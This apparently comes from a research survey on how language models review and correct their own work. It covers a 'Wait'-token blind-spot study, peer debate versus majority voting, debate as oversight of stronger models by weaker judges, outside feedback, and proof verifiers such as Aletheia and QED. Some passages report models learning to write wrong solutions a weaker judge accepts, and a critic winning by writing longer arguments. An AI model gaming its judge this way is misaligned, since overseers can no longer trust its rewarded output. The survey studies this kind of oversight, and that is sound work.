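If a model corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own response, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in its correction rate. Tsui measured an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

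Missing knowledge can't explain this difference, because the models corrected the same errors elsewhere. The wrong text was also identical in both places, so being misled by it can't be the full explanation.

Adding "Wait" after an error in a model's own response reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "Wait" contains no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With reasoning on, it did so in 89.4%.

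Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five collections of ordinary training examples, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Reasoning models write much longer texts, which probably accounts for some of this difference.

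A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the model's average blind spot fell from 90% to 22%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about maths, but the blind spot also shrank on the maths problems, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more maths. Reasoning models, whose training contains many corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

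Tsui also found that two small models' activations differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or their own response. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

### What planted errors can't show

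The blind spot is much less informative about the mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This makes sense because the models made these errors despite whatever they knew, whereas they might never make a planted error themselves. Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. The models may have missed the rest because of missing knowledge, a shared misconception or something else.

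The benchmark also includes no request for models to review their own responses. A model would normally stop at the end of its own answer but reply to a user's message. So the 64.5% partly measures how rarely models recheck an answer without being asked. In ordinary self-critique, a user or a program asks for the review, and that request may prompt some of the same corrections as "Wait".

Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the result for "Wait" applies only to correcting mistakes. Adding "Wait" after a correct answer might lead a model to replace it with a wrong one.

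### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim to explain the blind spot mathematically, but their argument has serious problems. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and use a matrix to describe how it spreads as the model writes. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, indicates whether disturbances grow or shrink when the matrix is applied repeatedly. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when the relative size of its effect, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

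This threshold is zero when ρ is 1 and negative when ρ is larger. The formula therefore implies that almost any word should work on any model that has a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, but under their theory a model with that value has no blind spot. Their proof also derives the condition that κ must be *below* the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

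The theory doesn't match Tsui's experiment either. It assumes that an outside error enters as fixed text, while a model's own error enters as a disturbance in its internal state. But Tsui inserted both kinds of error as text.

Some of Petrova and Vejsiu's measurements are also inconsistent. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four models they tested, exactly Tsui's average for 14 models. But their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Tsui's explanation based on training data has much better support.

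### What each explanation predicts would help

| Explanation | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A retrieved source, a test result or another source of information | Rereading or reasoning for longer |
| Shared errors | A reviewer that makes different mistakes | More copies of the same model |
| Misleading draft | Solving the problem again without seeing the draft | Another review in the same conversation |
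| Little training in self-correction | "Wait", presenting the answer as someone else's, or training on corrections | Facts the model already knows |

Facts that a model recognises but can't reliably recall are a partial exception to the first row. The model could produce several possible answers and judge each one separately, without any new information. This would only work if one of them was right.

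These predictions also suggest why reasoning models barely improved in Lee and colleagues' tests when they reviewed their answers without help. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so an unused ability to correct errors is probably not the main obstacle. Their remaining mistakes are more likely to come from missing information, shared errors or misleading drafts, and adding "Wait" probably wouldn't fix many of them.

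## Does debate between models correct more errors than a vote?

Debate usually corrects no more errors than a vote when copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of communicating models and found that the models scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that sampled several answers or had a matching budget. Debate has a better record of helping a judge who knows less than the debaters.

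### Peer debate and judged debate

In *peer debate*, several instances of a model, none with a side to defend, first answer a question separately. In each round, every instance reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own answer. If three instances answer 12, 12 and 15, the one that answered 15 reads two arguments for 12, while each of the others reads one for 12 and one for 15. After the last round, a program takes the most common answer.

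In *judged debate*, two debaters argue for opposing answers, which are often assigned to them. In each round, both write an argument after reading what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The debaters keep the same answers throughout. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then reads the transcript and picks an answer. Irving and colleagues proposed this design in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

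### How much of the gain comes from the vote

Du and colleagues introduced peer debate in 2023. They reported significant gains over single answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). But a debate among several instances also ends in a vote on their answers, and the vote alone could raise accuracy.

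Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of debate and voting in *Debate or Vote*. They had five instances of one small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a vote among the opening answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. They also tested a sparse version, in which each instance read only some of the others' answers, and a centralised one, in which a single instance collected the answers and wrote the update. The vote without debate took much less computation, because a debate generates the same opening answers and then adds further rounds.

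| Method | Qwen2.5 7B (average % right) | Llama 3.1 8B (average % right) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Much of Qwen's gap comes from one benchmark of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote got 99 right and two rounds of debate got 76. Without that benchmark, the vote and the two-round debate are level at about 73% for Qwen, though the vote still leads by 2.5 points for Llama. So the table is good evidence that debate was no more accurate than the vote, but weaker evidence that it was less accurate. When Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with three GPT-4 instances on four benchmarks, debate and the vote were never more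 than about 1.5 points apart.

They also found a possible reason for some of the early enthusiasm for debate. When they used their own program to extract final answers on GSM8K, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' paper, debate appeared better, scoring 75.3% to the vote's 67.0%. The formatting problems that distort some tests of self-review can also distort tests of debate.

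### Why exchanging answers doesn't raise average accuracy

Suppose that two of three instances have the right answer, and that in each round every instance replaces its answer with one picked at random from the group's three current answers. Each then has a two-thirds chance of being right, so the expected number of right answers is still two, though the actual number can rise to three or fall as low as zero. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a *martingale*.

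A vote can do better because it turns a small lead for the right answer into a larger one. If three independent instances are again each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five instances, this rises to 68.3%.

Redrawing before the vote reduces this advantage. If the three instances redraw once and then vote, the majority is right 61.1% of the time, and with more rounds this falls towards 60%. Accuracy falls because the instances come to agree, and a vote among three identical answers is no more accurate than a single answer.

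Choi and colleagues proved a more general version. Each instance gives every possible answer a weight. Let S be the total of its weights and p the share on the right answer, which is also its chance of giving that answer. In each round it reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an option's weight for each instance that chose it. If the instances it reads have an average belief of p as well, it can expect np of their answers to be right. The weight on the right answer was pS, so

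expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

For example, an instance with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has p = 0.6. On average, 1.8 of three answers are right, so the expected value of p after the update is (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3), which is again 0.6.

The condition about average beliefs holds when identical instances all read one another's answers. It can fail when the instances differ or when each reads only some of the others' answers. The condition also holds for a single instance that rereads only its own answers, so the theorem covers a simple kind of self-review.

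The more important assumption is that instances count answers without weighing the arguments for them. People hope that one good argument will beat two bad ones in a debate, but this assumption rules that out. The theorem describes what happens if models treat one another's answers as votes, so it doesn't prove that debate can't work. Only experiments can show whether models do treat answers this way.

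The experiments give the theorem mixed support. On most of the benchmarks, the average accuracy of the five instances stayed roughly flat from the first round to the fifth, but on formal logic Qwen's fell from 49% to 40%. The published figures also start at round 1, where Qwen's instances averaged 54% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for single answers. If round 1 means the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, reading one another's work sharply lowered their accuracy on arithmetic, which the theorem doesn't predict.

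### What could make right answers spread

Debate can raise average accuracy if instances are more likely to keep or adopt right answers than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by using the answer key to stop instances from changing right answers. This set the damage rate to zero, as the key had in the early self-correction studies. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. They also tried two rules that use the majority answer in place of the key. These gave 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote's 76.9%.

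Confidence may also signal which answers are right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that beliefs drift towards the right answer if instances give more weight to confident peers and confidence is positively correlated with being right. More varied opening answers can raise the group's initial chance of success, but they don't create this drift. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift for models when training has made their private critiques of the discussion favour right answers.

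There is also a proof, published by Hu and colleagues in 2025, that debate can outperform a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the two results as only seemingly opposed. They rest on different assumptions about how a model instance uses the answers it reads, so both can be correct.

New information would also help, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that a discussion between copies of a model with the same prompt can't contain any information about the answer beyond what the prompt provides. A perfect reasoner would therefore learn nothing from it. A real model can fail to work out something the prompt implies, so the discussion might help it, but the benefit would come from extra computation, which more attempts would also provide.

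If each instance has different evidence, communication can be essential. Suppose three instances each receive one of three random digits, all 0 or 1, and must work out whether the sum is odd. Any two digits give no information about the answer, so the instances need all three. But debate helps only if the instances share their evidence and use it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence in a four-option test among instances of an open model, debate did worse than random guessing.

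### Reading other answers or only one's own

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether the other instances' answers are of any use. They ran ten instances of a small model for three rounds in three ways:

- In debate, each instance read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- In separate self-correction, each saw only its own previous answer.
- In a noise control, each read reasoning about unrelated problems, so its prompt was long but contained no relevant argument.

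All three ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into grade-school math problems, and from five difficult subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model and test | One answer (% right) | Debate | Noise control | Separate self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
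| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |

Separate self-correction beat debate in all six settings, although Llama's differences were small enough to be due to chance. With Qwen and Ministral, irrelevant reasoning did less harm than relevant reasoning, so prompt length can't explain all of the harm.

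Qwen's MMLU results look a lot like the redrawing example. After debate, its individual instances were right 59.9% of the time and their vote 60.7%. After separate self-correction, the instances were right 62.2% of the time and their vote 66.7%. More than half of the six-point gap between the votes arose because voting added only 0.8 points after debate, compared with 4.5 after separate self-correction. Voting helped less after debate because 90% of the instances already agreed on an answer, compared with 82% after separate self-correction.

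Bertalanič and Fortuna blame sycophancy, because Qwen's instances matched the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the instances deferred, because on average 87% of them already agreed before reading each other's answers, and an instance that kept its answer would usually have matched the majority. In the last round, the instances corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. At those rates, accuracy would level off at c/(c + d), or about 59%, very close to where it ended.

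Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is harder to explain away. Its instances abandoned 70% of their right answers in the last round. Debate failed on 100 cases that the instances solved when they corrected themselves separately. In 96 of those cases, at least one instance had the right answer before the debate began.

The result for Qwen on MMLU is less robust than it looks. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in three runs of 100 questions, so one bad run accounts for much of the gap. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and separate self-correction 60.0%, too close to tell apart.

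The success of separate self-correction also isn't strong evidence for self-critique. The first prompt set a four-line limit, so the later rounds gave the instances more room to reason. A single Qwen instance with a higher limit and an instruction to check its work also scored 66.7% on MMLU. It used 619 tokens per question, compared with 6,170 for self-correction and 17,401 for debate.

Limits on length can also make debate look worse than it is. When each reply could have only 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's final replies in the MMLU debates ended before they stated an answer, and debate trailed a vote by 26.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it trailed by 3.3. Some of Ferreira and colleagues' debate transcripts also grew longer than the models could read, without any warning. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind a vote to level with it.

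### More rounds

Debate rounds after the first seem to add little. Ferreira and colleagues tried different numbers of rounds with ten teams of mixed models. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat through the fifth round. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell as the debates went on.

In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, the first exchange changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But across 23 open models, a vote among nine separate answers did about as well as three instances debating for three rounds. Debate scored 91.2% to the vote's 91.0% on GSM8K, 76.5% to 76.8% on MMLU, and 78.3% to 80.6% on CommonsenseQA. Debate took 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the instances had to reread one another's replies.

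### Mixed models and personas

Different models should make different mistakes, so a mixed team might gain more from debate. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine separate answers from the same models. Mixed teams overturned wrong opening majorities 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams made from a single model. But debate still averaged 88.4%, against 89.4% for the vote, and won only 83 of the 320 comparisons. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly failed to beat the best single-model team.

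Giving copies of one model different personas is an easier way to create variety, but it may make debate less accurate than using no personas. Ferreira and colleagues wrote personas such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, compared with debate without personas. Very different personas lowered it less, so variety itself wasn't the cause. Choi and colleagues used more relevant roles and got mixed results. With a team that included a doctor and a psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On GSM8K, with a different set of roles, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

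The best evidence for mixed teams comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Panels of seven models judged factual claims and then discussed their verdicts, with some models instructed to hold a false belief about the topic. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

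In mixed panels, judges in the minority switched more often when they were wrong (27.8% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%). In uniform panels, they switched less often when wrong (8.6%) than when right (16.5%). Switching in the mixed panels thus favoured right answers, which it doesn't do in Choi and colleagues' model. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, and Carro and colleagues didn't compare these panels' discussions with a vote among the same judges.

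### Debating only the uncertain cases

Some systems save computation by reviewing only questions the models disagree on. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies debate for two rounds. Only questions that still split them two to one go to a further stage, which can overturn the majority.

The further stage improves on the vote if it is right on split questions more often than the majority is. If three equally accurate models make independent errors and a question has two possible answers, the majority in a two-to-one split is right exactly as often as a single model. For example, if each model is right 60% of the time, exactly two are right on 43.2% of questions and exactly one is right on 28.8%, so the majority is right in 60% of the splits. If each model is right 90% of the time, only 27% of questions cause a split, but the stage has to be right on more than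 90% of them. Real models share errors, which changes these numbers, and no stage of this kind can correct an error that all three models make.

### Debate before a judge

The usual baseline for judged debate is *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In the early experiments, the adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiments with people, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can point out that evidence.

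In both of those studies, the judge had to answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and debate beat the single adviser. A debater could help just by quoting the right passage. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on tasks that included maths, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over a single adviser. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered directly.

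Later studies have tested whether debate helps when the judge lacks ability or knowledge rather than access to a document. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in skill, but the overseer's chances fell in all four contests as the stronger model improved.

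*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gave judges the full problem and a proposed answer, in programming and visual logic puzzles. The single adviser defended its own answer, so it never had to argue for something it thought was wrong. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts with a single adviser, but in only 31% with a critic. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

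Carro and colleagues tested people and models on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words each.

| Judge | Right before the debate (%) | Right after the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
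| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

People's accuracy improved significantly with debate but not with a single adviser, where it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the two groups started about ten points apart and each had fewer than a hundred people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Combining people's separate verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate first did not raise it further.

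Most of the models already knew much more about these topics than the people did, so the debaters had less to teach them. That can't explain why Gemma, the weakest model in the table, did so much worse after reading the debate. Weak judges may find it hard to choose between two skilled advocates. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with this format than with debate, while the stronger judges scored about 3 points lower.

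### Why helping a judge differs from correcting the debaters

A debate can make a judge more accurate without correcting any of the debaters' errors. In the hidden-text experiments, the debaters had read the passage, and one of them may have had the correct answer from the start. The judge's improvement measures how much of the debaters' information reached the judge. In peer debate, the instances' own answers have to improve, and none of them may start with the correct answer.

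When one model argues both sides and then decides, the judge has the same knowledge as the debaters and probably shares many of their errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no benefit where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers. That paper tested judges weaker than the debaters, so it isn't direct evidence about a model judging itself, but the critic would presumably have little advantage there too.

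A judge's verdict can still improve the debaters' later answers if developers use it for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. In one version, the Gemini model also acted as a critic, writing a critique for the judge to read and earning a reward for persuading the judge to reject the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. Accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic than without it, when it declined as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

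The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining some objections.

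## What makes a model's review of its own work reliable?

Accurate outside feedback helps most, because it gives the model information it couldn't get by rereading its answer. A model also seems to review its own proofs better when the reasoning behind them is left out of the reviewing call, or when developers have trained it to judge proofs honestly. Nearly all the evidence for these two changes comes from mathematics. Little evidence so far suggests they would work on questions where experts disagree.

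### Tests, sources and proof checkers

A program test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the test itself is right, a failure proves that the code is wrong and gives the model a specific case to fix. A pass proves much less, because a bug may appear only on other inputs. Even so, running the code can correct many mistaken criticisms, as it did for the correct programs that Jin and Chen's models had rejected.

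A user's comment can also give the model information it lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how a large and a small model improve flawed responses with and without feedback on what was wrong. It uses 2,000 synthetic examples, made by corrupting responses in four ways, and 1,000 more naturalistic ones.

| Examples | Model | Issues resolved without feedback (%) | With feedback |
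|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Large | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Synthetic | Small | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Naturalistic | Large | 70 | 89 |
| Naturalistic | Small | 26 | 53 |

The small model improved by more percentage points, but it also had more to fix. On the naturalistic examples, feedback reduced the large model's unresolved issues by nearly two thirds (from 30% to 11%) and the small model's by just over a third (from 74% to 47%). So the large model arguably made better use of the feedback. The experiment concerned responses that had something to fix, so it didn't measure whether feedback makes good responses worse.

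Retrieval, in which a model looks up a source instead of relying on memory, removes some errors but leaves subtler ones. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes this in Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics. Without internet access, the model often cited papers that don't exist. Access alone didn't fix this, but after extensive training in using search, the model invented far fewer titles and authors. It then tended to cite real papers for results they don't contain. In one answer, it credited a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper that doesn't include it.

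To check a citation, a reviewer has to open the source and compare it with the claim. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built this check into QED, an open-source system that writes proofs for open problems. For each citation, QED's reviewer checks that the link works, that the title and authors match, that the exact theorem appears at the cited place, and that the proof satisfies all the theorem's conditions. When the researchers left this check out, one proof attempt based a key step on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes.

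A tool helps only with the kind of mistake it can catch. Letting Aletheia run Python barely reduced its calculation errors, probably because the model already calculated well.

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. The model has to write the proof in a formal language, and the checker reports a step that fails. An accepted proof almost certainly proves the theorem as written. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the intended question. As Feng and colleagues point out, it also can't determine whether a correct result is a major advance or trivial.

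### When correct feedback doesn't work

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use nearly perfect feedback. They gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, up to ten rounds to fix each wrong answer on nine tasks. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer and any full solution available, then explained what had gone wrong. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation revealed it. They used the answer key to stop each question once the model got it right, so accuracy could not fall from one round to the next.

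Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with that of an ideal model that makes full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% short of this target on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and 3% to 8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hardest task was an invented form of multiplication that applied hexadecimal rules to ordinary numbers. No model got more than 20% of those problems right.

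OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Across four tasks, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but the category presumably also includes cases where Claude followed the advice as well as it could and still got the problem wrong, which seems likely for the invented multiplication.

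A simpler version of the experiment, in which the models were told only that their answer was wrong, gives better evidence that they really do stick to wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick reached 85.9% on GPQA this way. If the questions had their usual four options, a program that never repeated a rejected option would have got them all right by its fourth attempt, and even ten random guesses would have found the right option about 94% of the time. With detailed feedback, Maverick reached 96.5%. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern on other multiple-choice tests, where models often kept returning to one or two options that had already failed.

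The tests didn't show why models keep their answers instead of revising them. Models weren't noticeably more likely to do this when they had been more confident, when the topic was more familiar, or when the problem needed more steps. The questions alone don't explain it either, because different models failed to revise their answers on different questions.

Making the models' word choices more random in each round barely helped. Results were better when the models also generated 25 answers per round and any that had already failed were discarded, but accuracy still fell short of the target. This suggests using a program to track the answers a test has ruled out, instead of relying on the model to avoid them.

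These models are now old. Jiang and colleagues saw some signs that stronger models accept feedback more readily, which would fit the high scores in Lee and colleagues' guided tests.

### Hiding the reasoning from the reviewer

Aletheia separates writing a proof from reviewing it. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier criticises it in ordinary language, and a Reviser corrects it. All three use the same underlying Gemini model. They repeat the process until the Verifier approves a solution or they reach a limit on attempts.

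Feng and colleagues chose this design because they had seen a model recognise flaws in its finished solution that it had missed while writing. It could do this when they separated the solution from the chain of thought behind it and added suitable prompts. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when solving a problem, or that a long chain of thought may act as misleading context, making a wrong solution seem more probable than it would on its own. They don't establish which explanation is right, and both could be.

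Aletheia scored 95.1% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the proofs. The previous best score was 65.7%, but that came from an older model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the review process. Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel, is a fairer comparison because it ran on the same underlying model as Aletheia. It scored lower than Aletheia at every level of computation that Feng and colleagues tried.

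Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the chain of thought, because Aletheia also has its own prompts and a separate revision step. But the approach doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Feng and colleagues cite Huang and Yang, who used a similar solver-verifier setup to bring GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO.

Aletheia can also decline to answer, an outcome that the repair and damage rates leave out. If the Verifier never approves a solution, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 98.3% on those. On FutureMath Basic, a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got over 82% of those right. At those rates, a user would receive fewer than 11 wrong solutions per 100 problems.

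Feng and colleagues worked with mathematicians, who have limited time to check proofs, and found it useful for a model to decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as failures, so it understates the value of a reviewer that can decline.

### Aletheia on 700 open problems

The Verifier was much less reliable on harder problems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Mathematicians then checked every solution the Verifier approved.

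| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions approved by the Verifier | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to mark | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 solutions that the mathematicians could mark, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed and only 6.5% answered the intended question. Feng and colleagues used a weaker model here than the one that scored 95.1%, which may explain some of the drop.

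The difficulty of the problems probably accounts for more. If the model can solve most of the problems on a test, most of the solutions that reach the Verifier are right, so most of its approvals will be right too. On the Erdős problems, Aletheia found a technically correct solution to only 63. For the other 637, it had only flawed or ambiguous solutions or none at all, and the Verifier approved a flawed one for 137 of them, or about 22%. A reviewer with that error rate might look good on an easy test because it would see few failures, but here its false approvals outnumbered the problems solved correctly.

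When a model keeps submitting proofs until the reviewer approves one, a flawed proof is more likely to get through. If the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of flawed proofs and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten flawed proofs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This can happen even if the proofs aren't written to fool the reviewer.

The 50 solutions to unintended questions are a different kind of failure. Feng and colleagues noticed that the model tended to give ambiguous questions the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would see that it couldn't be the intended one. The Verifier evidently accepted those readings too. Hiding the chain of thought can't prevent this if the same model misreads the question the same way both times. A formal proof checker might not prevent it either, because it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

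The review still saved the mathematicians a lot of work, because they had to read 212 solutions to find 13 good ones instead of checking an attempt at every problem. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and none of the four new results was significant enough for a research paper on its own.

Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and about twice the computation, on the 13 problems, and it solved eight. This comparison favours Aletheia because they chose the 13 from problems Aletheia had solved. Deep Think may have been able to solve others that Aletheia missed.

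### Stricter checks in QED

An and colleagues designed QED around specific failures they had seen in models' proofs. Its reviewer receives the problem and the finished proof, but not the author's reasoning or earlier attempts. It first compares the problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes, and rejects the proof if they differ. This comparison targets the misreading that spoiled 50 of Aletheia's solutions. The reviewer then checks whether the proof is complete, whether the citations are accurate and whether the parts of the argument fit together. Only a proof that passes all these checks gets a line-by-line review.

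The author also has to mark the steps that are new and difficult and write them out in full. An and colleagues added this rule because models tended to explain routine steps at length and skip over the hard ones with words like "clearly". When they tested two probability problems without the rule, the model proved the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half.

QED solved five of 18 research projects from specialists in several fields, who knew of no existing solution to any of them. In the runs where GPT-5.5 was the reviewer, it accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and the specialists confirmed that all 17 were correct.

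This is a good result, but 17 proofs is a small sample. If 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance, (1 − 0.16)¹⁷, that all 17 were correct. An error rate of up to roughly 16% among accepted proofs therefore remains plausible. The uncertainty may be greater, because the calculation treats the proofs as independent. QED solved only five projects, so several of the 17 probably deal with the same or related problems.

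The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejections were mistaken. A very strict reviewer could accept only correct proofs while rejecting many other correct ones. Such strictness may be sensible for open research problems, where experts' time is scarce and the system can try again. It would make less sense for a routine task where most first attempts are right.

An and colleagues report that their earliest version used one model to write and review proofs in separate calls, and that it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. They concluded that hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer wasn't enough. But GPT-5.5 also filled both roles in the runs that produced the 17 correct proofs, so the reviewer doesn't always have to be a different model. The more detailed checks may have caught some of the flaws that a model tends to miss in its own work, or GPT-5.5 may simply be a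 better reviewer than the models in the early version. They didn't test these explanations separately because each extra proof would have taken more of the specialists' time.

### Training a model to criticise honestly

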